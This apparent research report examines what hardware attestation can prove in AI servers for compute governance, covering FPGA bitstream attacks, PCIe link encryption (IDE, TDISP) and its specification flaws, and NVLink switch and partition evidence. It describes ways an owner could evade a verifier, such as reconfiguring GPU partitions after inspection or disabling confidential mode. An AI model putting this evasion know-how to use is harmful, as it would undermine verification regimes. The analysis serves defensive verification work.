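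Ender and colleagues could not mount the attack on Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, which seem to check the bitstream continuously as it loads. These chips can also require a public-key signature. *BOLT* (2025), a design for private data lookups on FPGAs, describes how current devices authenticate the bitstream with a public key, decrypt it and only then load it into the logic.

The signature check also has a flaw in the silicon. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, found a way around the check with a chip anyone can buy, public documentation and a program that could test about two million altered bitstreams a day. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), an attacker can load arbitrary bitstreams without an authentication error on chips that use signatures but don't enforce encryption. The board's manufacturer can prevent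 this by programming a fuse that forces encryption. Ender and colleagues recommend enforcing both protections, because signatures stop Starbleed and encryption stops JustSTART.

The same model of FPGA can therefore be well or badly protected, depending on which fuses the board's manufacturer programmed and which design software produced the bitstream. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) reports that, in some circumstances, AMD's software gave insecure settings to encrypted bitstreams for UltraScale chips with several dies. An attacker could use one of these files to forge others that any device with the same key would accept. A verifier should ask about the fuses and the software version as well as the chip model.

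An owner with a laboratory may also be able to extract secrets from an FPGA. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack that drops the supply voltage so fast that the chip cannot erase its secrets, which gives the attacker unlimited time to read them. Researchers demonstrated it on a 7-Series chip, whose built-in voltage monitor reacted too slowly.

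### Roots of trust for programmable logic, and in it

NVIDIA's switch tray shows that a manufacturer can measure a board FPGA in a commercial product. The FPGA in that tray has an external root of trust. According to NVIDIA, if two firmware packages contain the same FPGA image, the FPGA's measurements match the reference values from either package, so an FPGA that skipped an unnecessary update will still pass attestation.

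Intel and Lattice Semiconductor instead put the root of trust in programmable logic. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR) uses a MAX 10 FPGA to check the server's start-up firmware before the CPU runs any instructions. It also filters malicious traffic on the system buses and can restore damaged firmware from a protected copy. Intel (2021) offered PFR as an option for servers with third-generation Xeon processors and published its design.

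Lattice sells FPGAs for the same role. Its *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* includes a demonstration of one working with several devices that contain Caliptra. According to Lattice's *Tektagon™ XFR Platform Root of Trust Hardware Security Solution*, AMI, the BMC firmware supplier, has a product for a Lattice FPGA that checks other components' firmware and restores it if necessary. These are the companies' own claims.

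A root of trust in programmable logic could remove the unmeasured CPLD from the boot path. If one chip both checks the firmware and controls the resets and flash connections, no other chip can change those connections after the check and before the firmware starts. Cisco's FPGA combined similar functions, though, so the design is only as secure as the mechanism that authenticates the root's own bitstream.

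That bitstream changes over time. Intel's PFR release notes list a February 2023 version whose debug-signed and production-signed builds have different security version numbers. A verifier would want signed evidence of which build a server has, and PFR's checks and repairs inside the machine don't provide that by themselves.

Intel had earlier used the MAX 10 this way on an accelerator card, where it was both the management controller and the root of trust. Intel (2019) lists features meant to block unauthorised designs, revoke old ones and prevent disruptive commands, including those from the server's own BMC. The protection against disruptive commands would matter most in a governed system.

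### Power supplies and other small controllers

The microcontroller in a power supply could cut the power or damage the server. In a governed system, this denial of service mostly hurts the owner, who can switch the machine off anyway. Deception is more useful to an owner because the server keeps working while a part reports something false or helps another part do so. The table separates denial of service from deception for several small parts.

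| Part | Denial of service | Possible deception | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-supply controller | Cut the power | Report a lower power draw | Inspector's electricity meter |
| Fan controller | Let the server overheat | Report fan speeds that suggest light use | Inspector's own temperature or airflow readings |
| Small controller on a GPU module | Hold the GPU in reset, if wired to do so | Give the BMC a false reading or serial number | The GPU's certificate and signed evidence |
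| CPLD | Stop the server from starting | Start a part from unchecked firmware | Evidence from an internal root in that part |

Denial of service can still help an owner who wants to avoid a check. If the power fails just as the verifier sends a request, the owner can blame a faulty supply for the missing evidence. A verifier that treats missing evidence as a failed check doesn't have to determine whether the excuse is true.

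A verifier can reasonably leave a power-supply or fan controller unattested if it ignores that controller's readings and the controller cannot affect other parts. Whether it can affect them depends on the board. A controller that shares a management bus with the voltage regulators may be able to send them commands, as the previous section described, while one on a separate branch could do much less. Whether the DGX B300's unexplained "SMA" entries matter would also depend on whether the components they refer to can affect others.

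## Retimers and PCIe switches on the data path, and what link encryption protects

Retimers and PCIe switches carry the server's working data, including training examples on their way to a GPU, results on their way back and the commands that tell the GPU what to compute, whereas the parts covered so far mostly handle control signals and management traffic. The DGX H100 has ten retimers and three PCIe switches, and only one of the thirteen has an external root of trust. A verifier could perhaps leave the other twelve unattested if the server encrypts its PCIe traffic, because a chip that handles only ciphertext cannot read the data or change it without being detected.

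### Redrivers, retimers and switches

A PCIe link to a GPU usually has sixteen lanes, each with one pair of wires in each direction. In PCIe 5.0, the version that Hopper GPUs use, each lane carries 32 billion bits a second each way. At that speed, the signal weakens so much over a few tens of centimetres of circuit board that the receiver cannot reliably distinguish a one from a zero.

The simplest remedy for signal loss across the board is a redriver, an analogue amplifier that boosts the frequencies the board weakened most. It amplifies noise along with the signal and does not convert the signal into bits.

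A retimer recovers the timing from the signal itself, decides for each interval whether it received a one or a zero, holds the result in a small buffer and transmits a new signal without the noise. It also takes part in link training, the start-up phase in which the two ends exchange known patterns, agree on a speed and a number of lanes, and tune their circuits to the wiring. Because a retimer divides the wiring into two stretches, it trains with the neighbour on each side. After training, it should pass the bits on unchanged.

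A PCIe switch handles whole packets, and each of its ports is the end of a link. The switch checks each incoming packet for errors, reads the destination in the header and sends the packet out of the right port. Its configuration determines whether two devices below it can exchange packets directly or only through the CPU.

The table shows what each part could do in the worst case, with hostile firmware or circuits and unencrypted traffic.

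| | Redriver | Retimer | PCIe switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | No | Yes, bit by bit | Yes, as whole packets |
| Alter | Only by corrupting the signal | Yes, with a corrected check code | Yes |
| Delay | No | Briefly, because its buffer is small | Yes |
| Drop | Only by cutting the link | Yes, but the sender repeats lost packets | Yes |
| Redirect | No | No, because it has one way out | Yes |

Every PCIe packet carries a check code that the sender calculates with a public formula, so a part that alters a packet can calculate a new code. Dropping a packet is harder for a retimer, because the receiver detects the gap in packet numbers and requests a retransmission. To hide the loss, the retimer would have to acknowledge the packet itself and renumber all the later ones. A switch can drop a packet without doing this, because it is the legitimate receiver on each link and can acknowledge the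 packet before discarding it. If the packet was a read request, the sender eventually times out waiting for a response, but a write needs no response, so its loss could go undetected.

The retimer column probably overstates what an attacker could achieve with new firmware alone. In a typical retimer, fixed circuits carry the data and the firmware mainly tunes them, so an attacker might need a different chip to read or alter the packets. Installing firmware is easy for an owner. An administrator updates the two retimers on the DGX H100's motherboard tray through the BMC, and the sample update in NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* took nine seconds.

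A retimer that could read the data would also need a way to get it out. Apart from the PCIe link, its only connection is normally a slow management bus. An I2C bus running at one million bits a second could carry one bit for every 512,000 that cross a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link in one direction. That is fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a millisecond, but far too slow to copy a training dataset.

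### What an interposer would cost

An owner could instead replace the retimer with a purpose-built interposer, which might have a fast connection of its own. Research on memory buses shows that interposers can be cheap. Battering RAM, described in the section on management buses, needed about $50 of parts. WireTap, which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University published in 2025, recorded memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000.

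Those prices are a poor guide to the cost of attacking PCIe. Both attacks were on DDR4 memory, where each data wire carries at most about 3.2 billion bits a second. A PCIe 5.0 lane carries ten times as many, and PCIe 6.0 doubles that by using four voltage levels instead of two. A memory bus also has separate wires for its timing signals, whereas a PCIe receiver has to recover the timing from the data and tune itself to the wiring. A simple adapter that works on a memory bus would probably ruin a PCIe signal.

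However, a commercial retimer already solves the hardest part of this problem, and test equipment makers sell analysers that record PCIe traffic at full speed. The analysers cost far more than $1,000, though probably little compared with an eight-GPU server. Researchers have also reconstructed neural networks from traffic on memory and PCIe buses, in work from 2020 and 2021 cited in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

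### How PCIe IDE works

PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is the standard's defence against hostile components on the link. It encrypts data above the layers that handle the wiring and resend packets, so a retimer receives data already encrypted.

Encryption setup starts with an SPDM session. Trusted firmware on the CPU side checks the device's certificate and agrees on session keys with the device, as described in the first section. The firmware then creates separate keys for the link, sends them to the device inside the encrypted session and loads the same keys into the PCIe port at the CPU's end. Once both ends have the keys, they switch to encrypted packets.

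For each packet, the sender calculates:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(key, counter, header, payload)

AES-GCM is a widely used method that encrypts data and authenticates it in one operation. It encrypts the payload and normally leaves the header readable, but its authentication tag covers both. The receiver recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key, and if an interposer has changed a single bit of the header or payload, the two tags won't match.

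The counter lets the receiver detect replayed and removed packets. Each end keeps its own count and increases it with every packet. If an interposer resends an old packet, the receiver checks it against a newer count and the tag fails. If an interposer removes a packet, the two counts no longer match, so the next packet's tag fails. The sender must never reuse a count with the same key, because AES-GCM would then encrypt two payloads with the same stream of random-looking bits, and anyone who combined the ciphertexts could learn how the payloads differ. The two ends therefore need new keys before the counter runs out.

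IDE comes in two forms. Link IDE encrypts everything between two neighbouring ports, so a switch on the route decrypts each packet, reads it and encrypts it again for the next link. Selective IDE encrypts a chosen stream of packets from the CPU's port to the device. A switch between them reads the header to find the destination but has no key for the payload.

A retimer has no keys under either link IDE or selective IDE, so link IDE is enough to keep data from retimers. Only selective IDE also keeps it from switches. If a data sheet lists "IDE support" without saying which form, readers can't tell whether the verifier still has to trust every switch.

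### TDISP's states

IDE protects the path to a device, but it doesn't give a protected virtual machine a way to check whether the device is fit to handle its data. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) adds that check. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor, such as the one the virtual machine runs in. TDISP moves a device, or one part of a shared device, through a fixed series of states.

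In the unlocked state, the host's ordinary software can configure the device, for example by changing its address ranges. The device cannot access the virtual machine's protected memory, and the virtual machine should not send it secrets.

The host then asks the device to lock. The device confirms that the encryption keys are in place and freezes the settings that affect security. The virtual machine can now examine the locked device's certificates, signed measurements and configuration report, but it still cannot exchange protected data with the device. If the virtual machine checked the settings before they were frozen, the host could change them after the check.

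If the device passes the virtual machine's check, the virtual machine starts it and the device enters the running state. To start, the device must receive the random number it issued when it locked, so the host cannot unlock and reconfigure it unnoticed between the check and the start. Once running, the device can read and write protected memory directly, and it accepts the virtual machine's protected commands.

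If someone changes a frozen setting or the encrypted link fails, the device moves to an error state. It stops handling protected traffic and must not reveal any secrets it still holds. To use it again, the host has to return it to the unlocked state and repeat the whole process.

TDISP locks the device's own settings but not those of the retimers and switches on the path to it. Its designers could leave these components out because selective IDE is supposed to protect the secrecy and integrity of the data whatever these components do. Ignoring them is therefore justified only if both ends support IDE, the server has it enabled, the keys are at the right ends, and the specification has no flaws.

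### Support on paper and in released software

For the first condition, the CPU and GPU must both support IDE and TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let encrypted packets through, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A retimer doesn't need to support IDE.

Recent server CPUs have the hardware for this scheme. In 2025 Intel announced that its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores support TDX Connect, Intel's version of the scheme, but said customers would also need suitable devices, operating systems and virtual machine software. AMD's equivalent is SEV-TIO.

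The software has taken longer. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (2025), a set of changes for version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, added a common framework for these features and the code to set up link encryption on AMD processors. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* describes only skeleton support for TDISP. The next set of AMD changes, Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* (February 2026), covers locking and accepting a device but leaves direct access to protected memory for a third phase. Intel was at a similar stage. In December 2025, it still expected the first production release of TDX Connect to come with a later version of its TDX software (Intel, 2025).

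NVIDIA's released software protects the CPU-to-GPU link differently. NVIDIA (2025) says in its August 2025 release notes that the confidential mode of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs uses a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that holds encrypted data in transit. The processor blocks the GPU from accessing the virtual machine's protected memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it to the buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

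This already prevents retimers and switches from reading most data, even on Hopper. Gu and colleagues found that on an H100, the GPU driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with a processor on the GPU, and the two derive all their encryption keys from that session. The protection isn't complete. According to the conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the driver's commands to one of the GPU's control processors are encrypted, but the data that organises their queue is not.

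Encrypting in software takes more work than IDE does. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) compares the steps needed for a transfer between a protected virtual machine and an accelerator. Software encryption needed three copies of the data and four rounds of encryption or decryption, two of them in software. With IDE and direct access to a protected buffer, the transfer needed one copy and two rounds, and hardware did both rounds at full speed. On a simulated Arm processor, the average overhead was 49 times the normal running time with software encryption and 0.7 times with the direct method. These figures come from an early simulation of a different type of processor, so they are weak evidence of the overhead on an NVIDIA server.

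Measurements on NVIDIA's B300 show a much smaller loss. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that in confidential mode, matrix multiplication inside the GPU ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but a language model server lost 13 to 27 per cent of its throughput. They attribute this loss to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, where encrypted transfers are slow to set up and have to wait for one another. NVIDIA's own tests on the same type of system showed a drop of only 1.0 to 7.5 per cent (*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*). NVIDIA had adapted the serving software to reduce waiting on the link, which may explain much of the difference.

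An owner who loses a quarter of a server's output to encryption has a good reason to leave it off. A verifier therefore needs repeated evidence of the GPU's mode. According to Gu and colleagues, the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. An owner could pass a check in confidential mode and then restart the GPU with that mode off.

Large training runs are a bigger problem than request serving. They usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory. In an eight-GPU server, this traffic may pass through a PCIe switch. NVIDIA lists the feature as incompatible with confidential mode in the August 2025 release. With that release, the owner of a training cluster had to choose between GPUDirect RDMA, where nothing on the PCIe link hid the data from the switch,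 and a slower encrypted route.

The table compares the GPU generations.

| GPU generation | CPU-to-GPU protection | IDE and TDISP in released software |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Software encryption with bounce buffers | Not used |
| Blackwell with Intel or AMD CPUs | Software encryption with bounce buffers | Not used in the August 2025 release; no later support confirmed |
| Rubin | Rack-wide protection announced | Not confirmed |

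NVIDIA's software for Blackwell lagged behind its hardware plans. Intel says NVIDIA planned to support direct protected access on these GPUs, but NVIDIA's 2026 account of its B300 tests, which used a newer driver, mentions neither IDE nor TDISP. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* presents bounce buffers as the solution available today and describes a design by Intel and NVIDIA that covers the H100, H200, B200 and B300.

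NVIDIA claims that Rubin has the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, but the claim does not cover how each link is protected. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, as in the Grace Blackwell racks, the CPU connects to its GPUs through a chip-to-chip version of NVLink instead of PCIe, so IDE would mainly matter for network adapters and drives. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Rubin server pairs its GPUs with two Intel Xeon 6 processors, according to the confidential-computing company Super Protocol (2026), so PCIe would remain on the path between CPU and GPU. A verifier should ask NVIDIA which method protects that connection.

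### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects the two ends of a link from whatever lies between them. In a rented server, the ends are the customer's virtual machine and a genuine GPU, and the cloud company's equipment is between them. In a governed system, the owner may control one of the ends.

With NVIDIA's bounce buffers, software in the virtual machine holds the keys. An owner who chooses that software has the keys and the unencrypted data, and does not need to tamper with a retimer. IDE moves the link keys into firmware that the virtual machine cannot read, such as Intel's TDX software, but the virtual machine still handles the unencrypted data.

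A verifier therefore gains little from link encryption if the owner can run any software it likes on the CPU. Suppose instead that an agreement requires the owner to run an approved program that records how much work each GPU does. The CPU's attestation can show that this program started in a protected virtual machine, and the GPU can attest to its own firmware. Encryption then stops the owner from altering the program's commands to the GPU, or the GPU's replies, as they pass through a switch.

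The verifier also has to authenticate the device at each end of the link. The SPDM session ties the GPU's end to a certificate, which the verifier can compare with a list of declared GPUs. The certificate doesn't show where the GPU is, as the section on genuine parts in undeclared machines explains. Authenticating the CPU's end depends on the processor's attestation key staying secret, and the TEE.fail attack, covered in the same section, extracted such keys with a memory interposer.

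Using the same keys for a long time is a smaller worry. The August 2025 release could not replace keys during operation on Blackwell, or on Hopper when one virtual machine used all eight GPUs. (Hopper's NVLink traffic is also unencrypted in that eight-GPU mode, which the next section covers.) To get new keys, the operator has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker with physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break the encryption or the key. An owner who wanted to collect a lot of ciphertext could avoid restarting, so a governance scheme might set a maximum running time.

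### Three flaws in the specification

The fourth condition failed in December 2025. Four Intel employees had found three flaws in the IDE specification itself, so a product could follow the standard correctly and still be vulnerable. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes the flaws and the response of PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe.

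CVE-2025-9612, which The Hacker News (2025) calls Forbidden IDE Reordering, concerns the order in which packets arrive. PCIe lets some kinds of packet overtake others but forbids cases that would cause errors. For example, a GPU might write a result to memory and then reply "finished" to a status request from the CPU. If the reply overtakes the write, the CPU will read old data instead of the result. IDE counts writes, requests and replies separately, so reordering packets of different kinds may leave every count correct. Because the receiving port lacked a check, an attacker could make some forbidden changes to the order without detection.

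CVE-2025-9613 concerns late answers to PCIe read requests. Each request carries a tag, a short number that the answer repeats so that the sender can match the two. If no answer arrives in time, the sender may reuse the tag for another request. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), the standard gave too little guidance on this reuse, and an answer could reach the wrong security context, such as a different protected virtual machine. An attacker who can delay answers could cause this.

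CVE-2025-9614 can occur when a device passes from one virtual machine to another. The two ends of the link should replace the encryption keys and clear any packets still in transit. If any packets remain, a write that belongs to the old virtual machine could take effect in the new one.

None of the three gives an attacker the encryption keys or a way to forge packets. The attacker has to delay or rearrange genuine packets, which a hostile PCIe switch could do. This would be harder for a retimer, which has a small buffer, but a purpose-built interposer could have a larger one.

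AMD rates the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10. As with the BMC flaws, the score is lower because the attacker needs high privileges and local access. An owner already has both, so the attack's complexity is the only real obstacle. When the flaws became public, there were no reports of anyone using them, and few servers relied on IDE.

PCI-SIG has drafted a change to the standard that improves detection of reordered packets. The change will be part of PCIe 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 products. The CERT Coordination Center expects firmware and hardware updates for existing products. Intel published guidance for each flaw on Xeon 6 and recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as extra protection against CVE-2025-9614. AMD believed its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected and was waiting for more detail from PCI-SIG.

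It is less clear which other products need repair. Of the 25 organisations that CERT Coordination Center lists, two are affected, four are not, and the status of the other nineteen was unknown at publication. NVIDIA is among the four unaffected but gave no public explanation, so its products might already have had the missing checks or might not have used the vulnerable features. Broadcom and Astera Labs, which make the motherboard PCIe switches and the retimers in the DGX H100, are not on the list. A retimer wouldn't need the fix because it doesn't process IDE packets, but a switch that uses link IDE might. A verifier who relies on IDE should therefore ask for evidence of the firmware version at both ends and at every switch that decrypts traffic.

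### What a part can still do to encrypted traffic

Even a sound version of IDE exposes some information to a retimer or switch. If the headers are readable, the device can see the type, size and destination of each packet, and it can always see the timing. Training repeats the same steps thousands of times, so its traffic probably has a recognisable rhythm. The owner would learn nothing new from this, but it might help a verifier, who could in principle install a trusted retimer that measures how busy a link is without being able to read the data.

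A hostile part can also stop the traffic. Under IDE, changing one bit makes a packet fail its integrity check, and the receiver then treats the stream as insecure. With TDISP, the virtual machine then loses the device until the host sets it up again. Confidential computing isn't designed to prevent this, and Gu and colleagues note that a host can deny service at any time. The verifier can treat a link failure during a check as missing evidence, as it would a power failure.

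A switch also keeps control over which of its ports can communicate. Selective IDE protects the streams that have keys, but it doesn't stop the switch from carrying other traffic to an undeclared device. Both ends of the encrypted stream would work normally and detect no error.

Encryption does not protect link speed, because the two ends train the link before they have any keys. A retimer that takes part in training could hold the link at a lower speed or use fewer of its lanes, which would reduce the owner's own performance. But an owner who has agreed to keep certain links slow has an incentive to speed them up. If the limit were a setting in the retimer's firmware, new firmware could remove it, and the encrypted traffic would flow faster. The manufacturer would therefore have to enforce the limit in a part that can attest to it, such as the GPU or the network adapter.

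## What NVLink switches and network adapters can prove about connections

An NVLink switch's certificate and a signed nonce are good evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA part, and its signed measurements show whether it runs approved firmware. To check a limit on how many chips an owner may connect, a verifier also needs to know that a particular set of GPUs, and no others, communicates through that switch. This is much harder to show because it depends on wiring and settings outside the chip. Network adapters have the same problem on a larger scale, since they connect servers to one another.

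### Eight Hopper GPUs and four switches

NVIDIA has a tool that checks all three claims, but only for machines that use Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs and four NVLink switches to a single protected virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, the August 2025 release supports only air-cooled servers with exactly this layout. The restriction helps a verifier, who knows in advance that twelve devices must respond.

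NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the order of the checks. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each one's settings allow confidential computing. It collects evidence from the GPUs and checks it locally or through NVIDIA's remote attestation service. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the switches. It then checks the topology, meaning whether the devices are connected as expected, and marks the GPUs as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work for them.

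The attestation results for each switch cover its certificates, signature, nonce and firmware version, and whether its measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*. They also show whether secure boot and debugging are on. The GPU results contain much the same information, plus the driver version. These results are strong evidence that the parts are genuine and run approved firmware. An outside service can also receive the original evidence. For example, a Google Cloud interface accepts a certificate chain and a signed SPDM report for each NVLink switch.

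The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* ends with a table of five stages, which shows "SUCCESS" for the topology check. The output doesn't list the links that the tool compared.

That line is also unsigned. The tool runs inside the virtual machine and does the topology check itself, even when NVIDIA's remote service has checked the devices. In a governed system, the owner may control the virtual machine and could print any result. An outside verifier would have to collect the signed reports and repeat the comparison on its own computer. This seems feasible, because NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* includes a command that loads saved evidence files and a nonce.

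The sample run uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. The command for saved files takes a single nonce, which the verifier could choose. If that nonce appears in all twelve reports, every device responded after the verifier's request, but this doesn't prove that the devices are in the same machine.

### Do the signed reports list their neighbours?

To prove which devices are connected, the reports would have to identify the devices at the other end of their links. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's results format has fields for this, which version 2.0 lacked. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a GPU's results can include its interfaces to NVLink switches. A switch's results can include an identifier for the switch and its interfaces to GPUs. With both lists, a verifier could compare the two sides of every connection. For eight GPUs and four switches, each of the 32 pairs should appear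 once in a GPU's list and once in a switch's list.

The topology check probably makes this comparison, but NVIDIA doesn't describe it or say whether the lists come from the signed reports or from the driver. Gu and colleagues found that a GPU's signed report contains measurements and a block of metadata that identifies the firmware and driver. If the lists are in that block, the signature covers them, but if the driver supplies them separately, an owner could edit them. Anyone with a suitable Hopper server could settle this by checking whether the identifiers appear in the signed part of a report.

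Signed lists would still leave some gaps. The fields are optional, so a verifier would have to reject any report without them. A GPU presumably receives a switch's identifier over NVLink. If the switch doesn't have to prove its identity at that point, an interposer could supply the identifier of a declared switch and connect the GPU to a different one. The lists also cover only links between GPUs and switches, so they might not reveal a link from one switch to another, which an owner could use to extend the network beyond the eight GPUs.

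### Unencrypted traffic

Protected PCIe encrypts PCIe traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains that encrypting NVLink traffic would have required every transfer to pass through the GPU's copy engine, a unit that moves data between memories. This adds delay, so NVIDIA changed the security model to trust the NVLink connection.

In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could therefore expose the data. A reply that appears to come from NVIDIA confirms that it could, but gives three reasons why the attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an analyser that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the analyser. This might also disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or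 corrupt data, which the user could notice. The reply calls the design an explicit tradeoff between performance and security.

These obstacles would hinder an intruder in somebody else's data centre, but an owner has time to modify boards and would itself be the user who notices the slowdown. The lack of analysers is probably the most important obstacle, and a state could overcome it. An owner has little reason to spy on its own training data, so the greater risk for a verifier is that a device on an unencrypted link could change what one GPU receives from another, for instance to falsify the records of an approved monitoring program.

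### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support came later than the hardware. In NVIDIA's August 2025 release, a protected virtual machine could have only one Blackwell GPU, so it had no NVLink traffic to protect. NVIDIA described this limit as temporary, and by mid-2026 two companies that sell confidential computing had tested protected virtual machines with multiple GPUs.

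Yin and Wang ran two B300 GPUs in one protected virtual machine. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes a second. They also started virtual machines with four GPUs but didn't complete the same test on them, and a software fault prevented the test with eight.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested confidential mode on all eight GPUs of a B200 server. When the server answered requests with a large language model, confidential mode reduced output by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. It reduced training performance on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. They assumed that the encryption was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

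As with PCIe encryption, a loss of that size gives an owner a reason to leave the protection off. If it held across a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the owner would lose the output of 1,000 to 1,300 of them. Protecting the network between servers could add to that loss, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it.

Encryption could also provide some evidence about connections. If only genuine GPUs can obtain the keys, a successful exchange shows that each GPU is communicating with another genuine one. An approved program could test every pair of GPUs this way and measure the speed. It could easily detect a missing link, because with NVLink disabled, Yin and Wang's communication software fell back to a network connection that ran at about 10 megabytes a second, roughly 50,000 times slower than NVLink. But the program couldn't rule out links to undeclared GPUs, which is necessary to verify a limit on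 connections.

### The software that sets up partitions

Software controls which of the physically wired connections the GPUs can use. A partition is a group of GPUs that can communicate over NVLink. In eight-GPU servers, a privileged program called Fabric Manager sets up the partitions. On Yin and Wang's B300 server, Fabric Manager offered fifteen partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

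According to Yin and Wang, a customer inside a partition can verify the virtual machine and the GPUs, including their confidential mode, and can see whether the NVLink connections are healthy. The customer can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables in the switches, because the host controls all three. An owner who had agreed to use the GPUs in pairs could connect all eight after an inspection without changing the switch firmware's hash.

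The customer may not be able to request evidence from the switches. *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, from the manual for the cloud management system OpenNebula, describes a common arrangement in which a separate service virtual machine controls the switches and customers' virtual machines receive only GPUs. A verifier who wanted that evidence would need another route, such as the BMC.

Hopper may be better in this respect. Protected PCIe puts the switches in the same virtual machine as the GPUs, and NVIDIA's guide lists Fabric Manager as a prerequisite, so Fabric Manager probably runs there too. The CPU's attestation could then cover it if the approved software image includes it. In the forum thread *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a respondent notes that whether Fabric Manager runs in the host or the virtual machine depends on the GPU generation. With Blackwell, NVIDIA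 added encryption but seems to have left control of partitions with the host.

Yin and Wang suggest signing the state of the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that supports attestation. A governance verifier would need the signed state more than the attestation, because a genuine copy of Fabric Manager will set up whatever partition an administrator requests.

The same gap exists in the GB200 rack. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that the default partition lets all GPUs in an NVLink network communicate. An administrator can create smaller partitions through a controller program or the NVOS command line. NVIDIA lists what the switch tray's roots of trust and TPM attest, and the list includes neither the partitions nor the state of any link.

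If an owner agreed to divide the rack's 72 GPUs into nine groups of eight, a few administrator commands could return them to one group without changing any of the evidence from the rack's nine switch trays.

### Rubin's rack-wide protection

NVIDIA's next-generation rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts all NVLink traffic and every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This description, like NVIDIA's own claim of rack-wide protection, is promotional and concerns secrecy more than topology. A rack could encrypt everything and still provide no signed list of which GPUs are in which partition.

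The NVLink 6 switch chip's own evidence is more promising because it includes hashes of configuration as well as firmware. If this configuration includes the partitions, a verifier could detect a change to them. Partitions differ between customers, so NVIDIA couldn't publish a single reference value. The verifier would have to calculate the expected hash for each agreed layout or record it during an inspection.

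NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) treat the wider problem as open. In the abstract of a conference talk, they describe it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, and to bind separate components together so that nobody can relay or substitute one.

A signed topology for a rack can be simple. Yin and Wang's B300 reported eighteen NVLink connections per GPU. If the GB200 rack has the same number, its 72 GPUs have 1,296 connections to eighteen switch chips (two in each switch tray), or one between every GPU and every switch chip. Each switch chip would therefore have to sign a list of 72 GPU identifiers, and the eighteen lists should be identical. An undeclared GPU would appear as an extra entry, and a missing GPU would leave a gap.

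The table compares what the evidence supports in each system.

| System | Genuine switch | Approved firmware | GPUs connected through the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode | Yes | Yes | Checked by NVIDIA's tool, but the lists may be unsigned |
| B300 server | Probably, through an external root of trust | Probably, through the same root | No signed partitions or routing tables |
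| GB200 rack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vera Rubin rack | Yes, signed by the switch chip | Yes | Unclear |

### Network adapters

NVLink stops at the edge of the server or rack, and network adapters carry the traffic beyond it. NVIDIA lists ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as supporting SPDM attestation. A verifier can establish that one of these adapters is genuine and, with reference values for its firmware release, that the firmware is approved.

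There is much less evidence about the network. None of the ConnectX-8 measurements described earlier identifies the device at the other end of a cable. A hash of the adapter's configuration might change if an owner enabled a port or raised its speed, but NVIDIA would have to confirm that the hash covers those settings. Even if it does, the hash would be the same whether the port was connected to a declared server in the next rack or an undeclared one in another building.

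BlueField-3's processor cores can run an operating system and software of the owner's choice, and that software can forward traffic. A verifier would need to know whether the measurements cover that software or only the firmware beneath it.

The earlier example of 10,000 GPUs in 139 racks would need 12,510 adapters, at 90 per GB300 rack. Even if every adapter attested successfully, the verifier would have evidence that each one was genuine but not that any two were connected.

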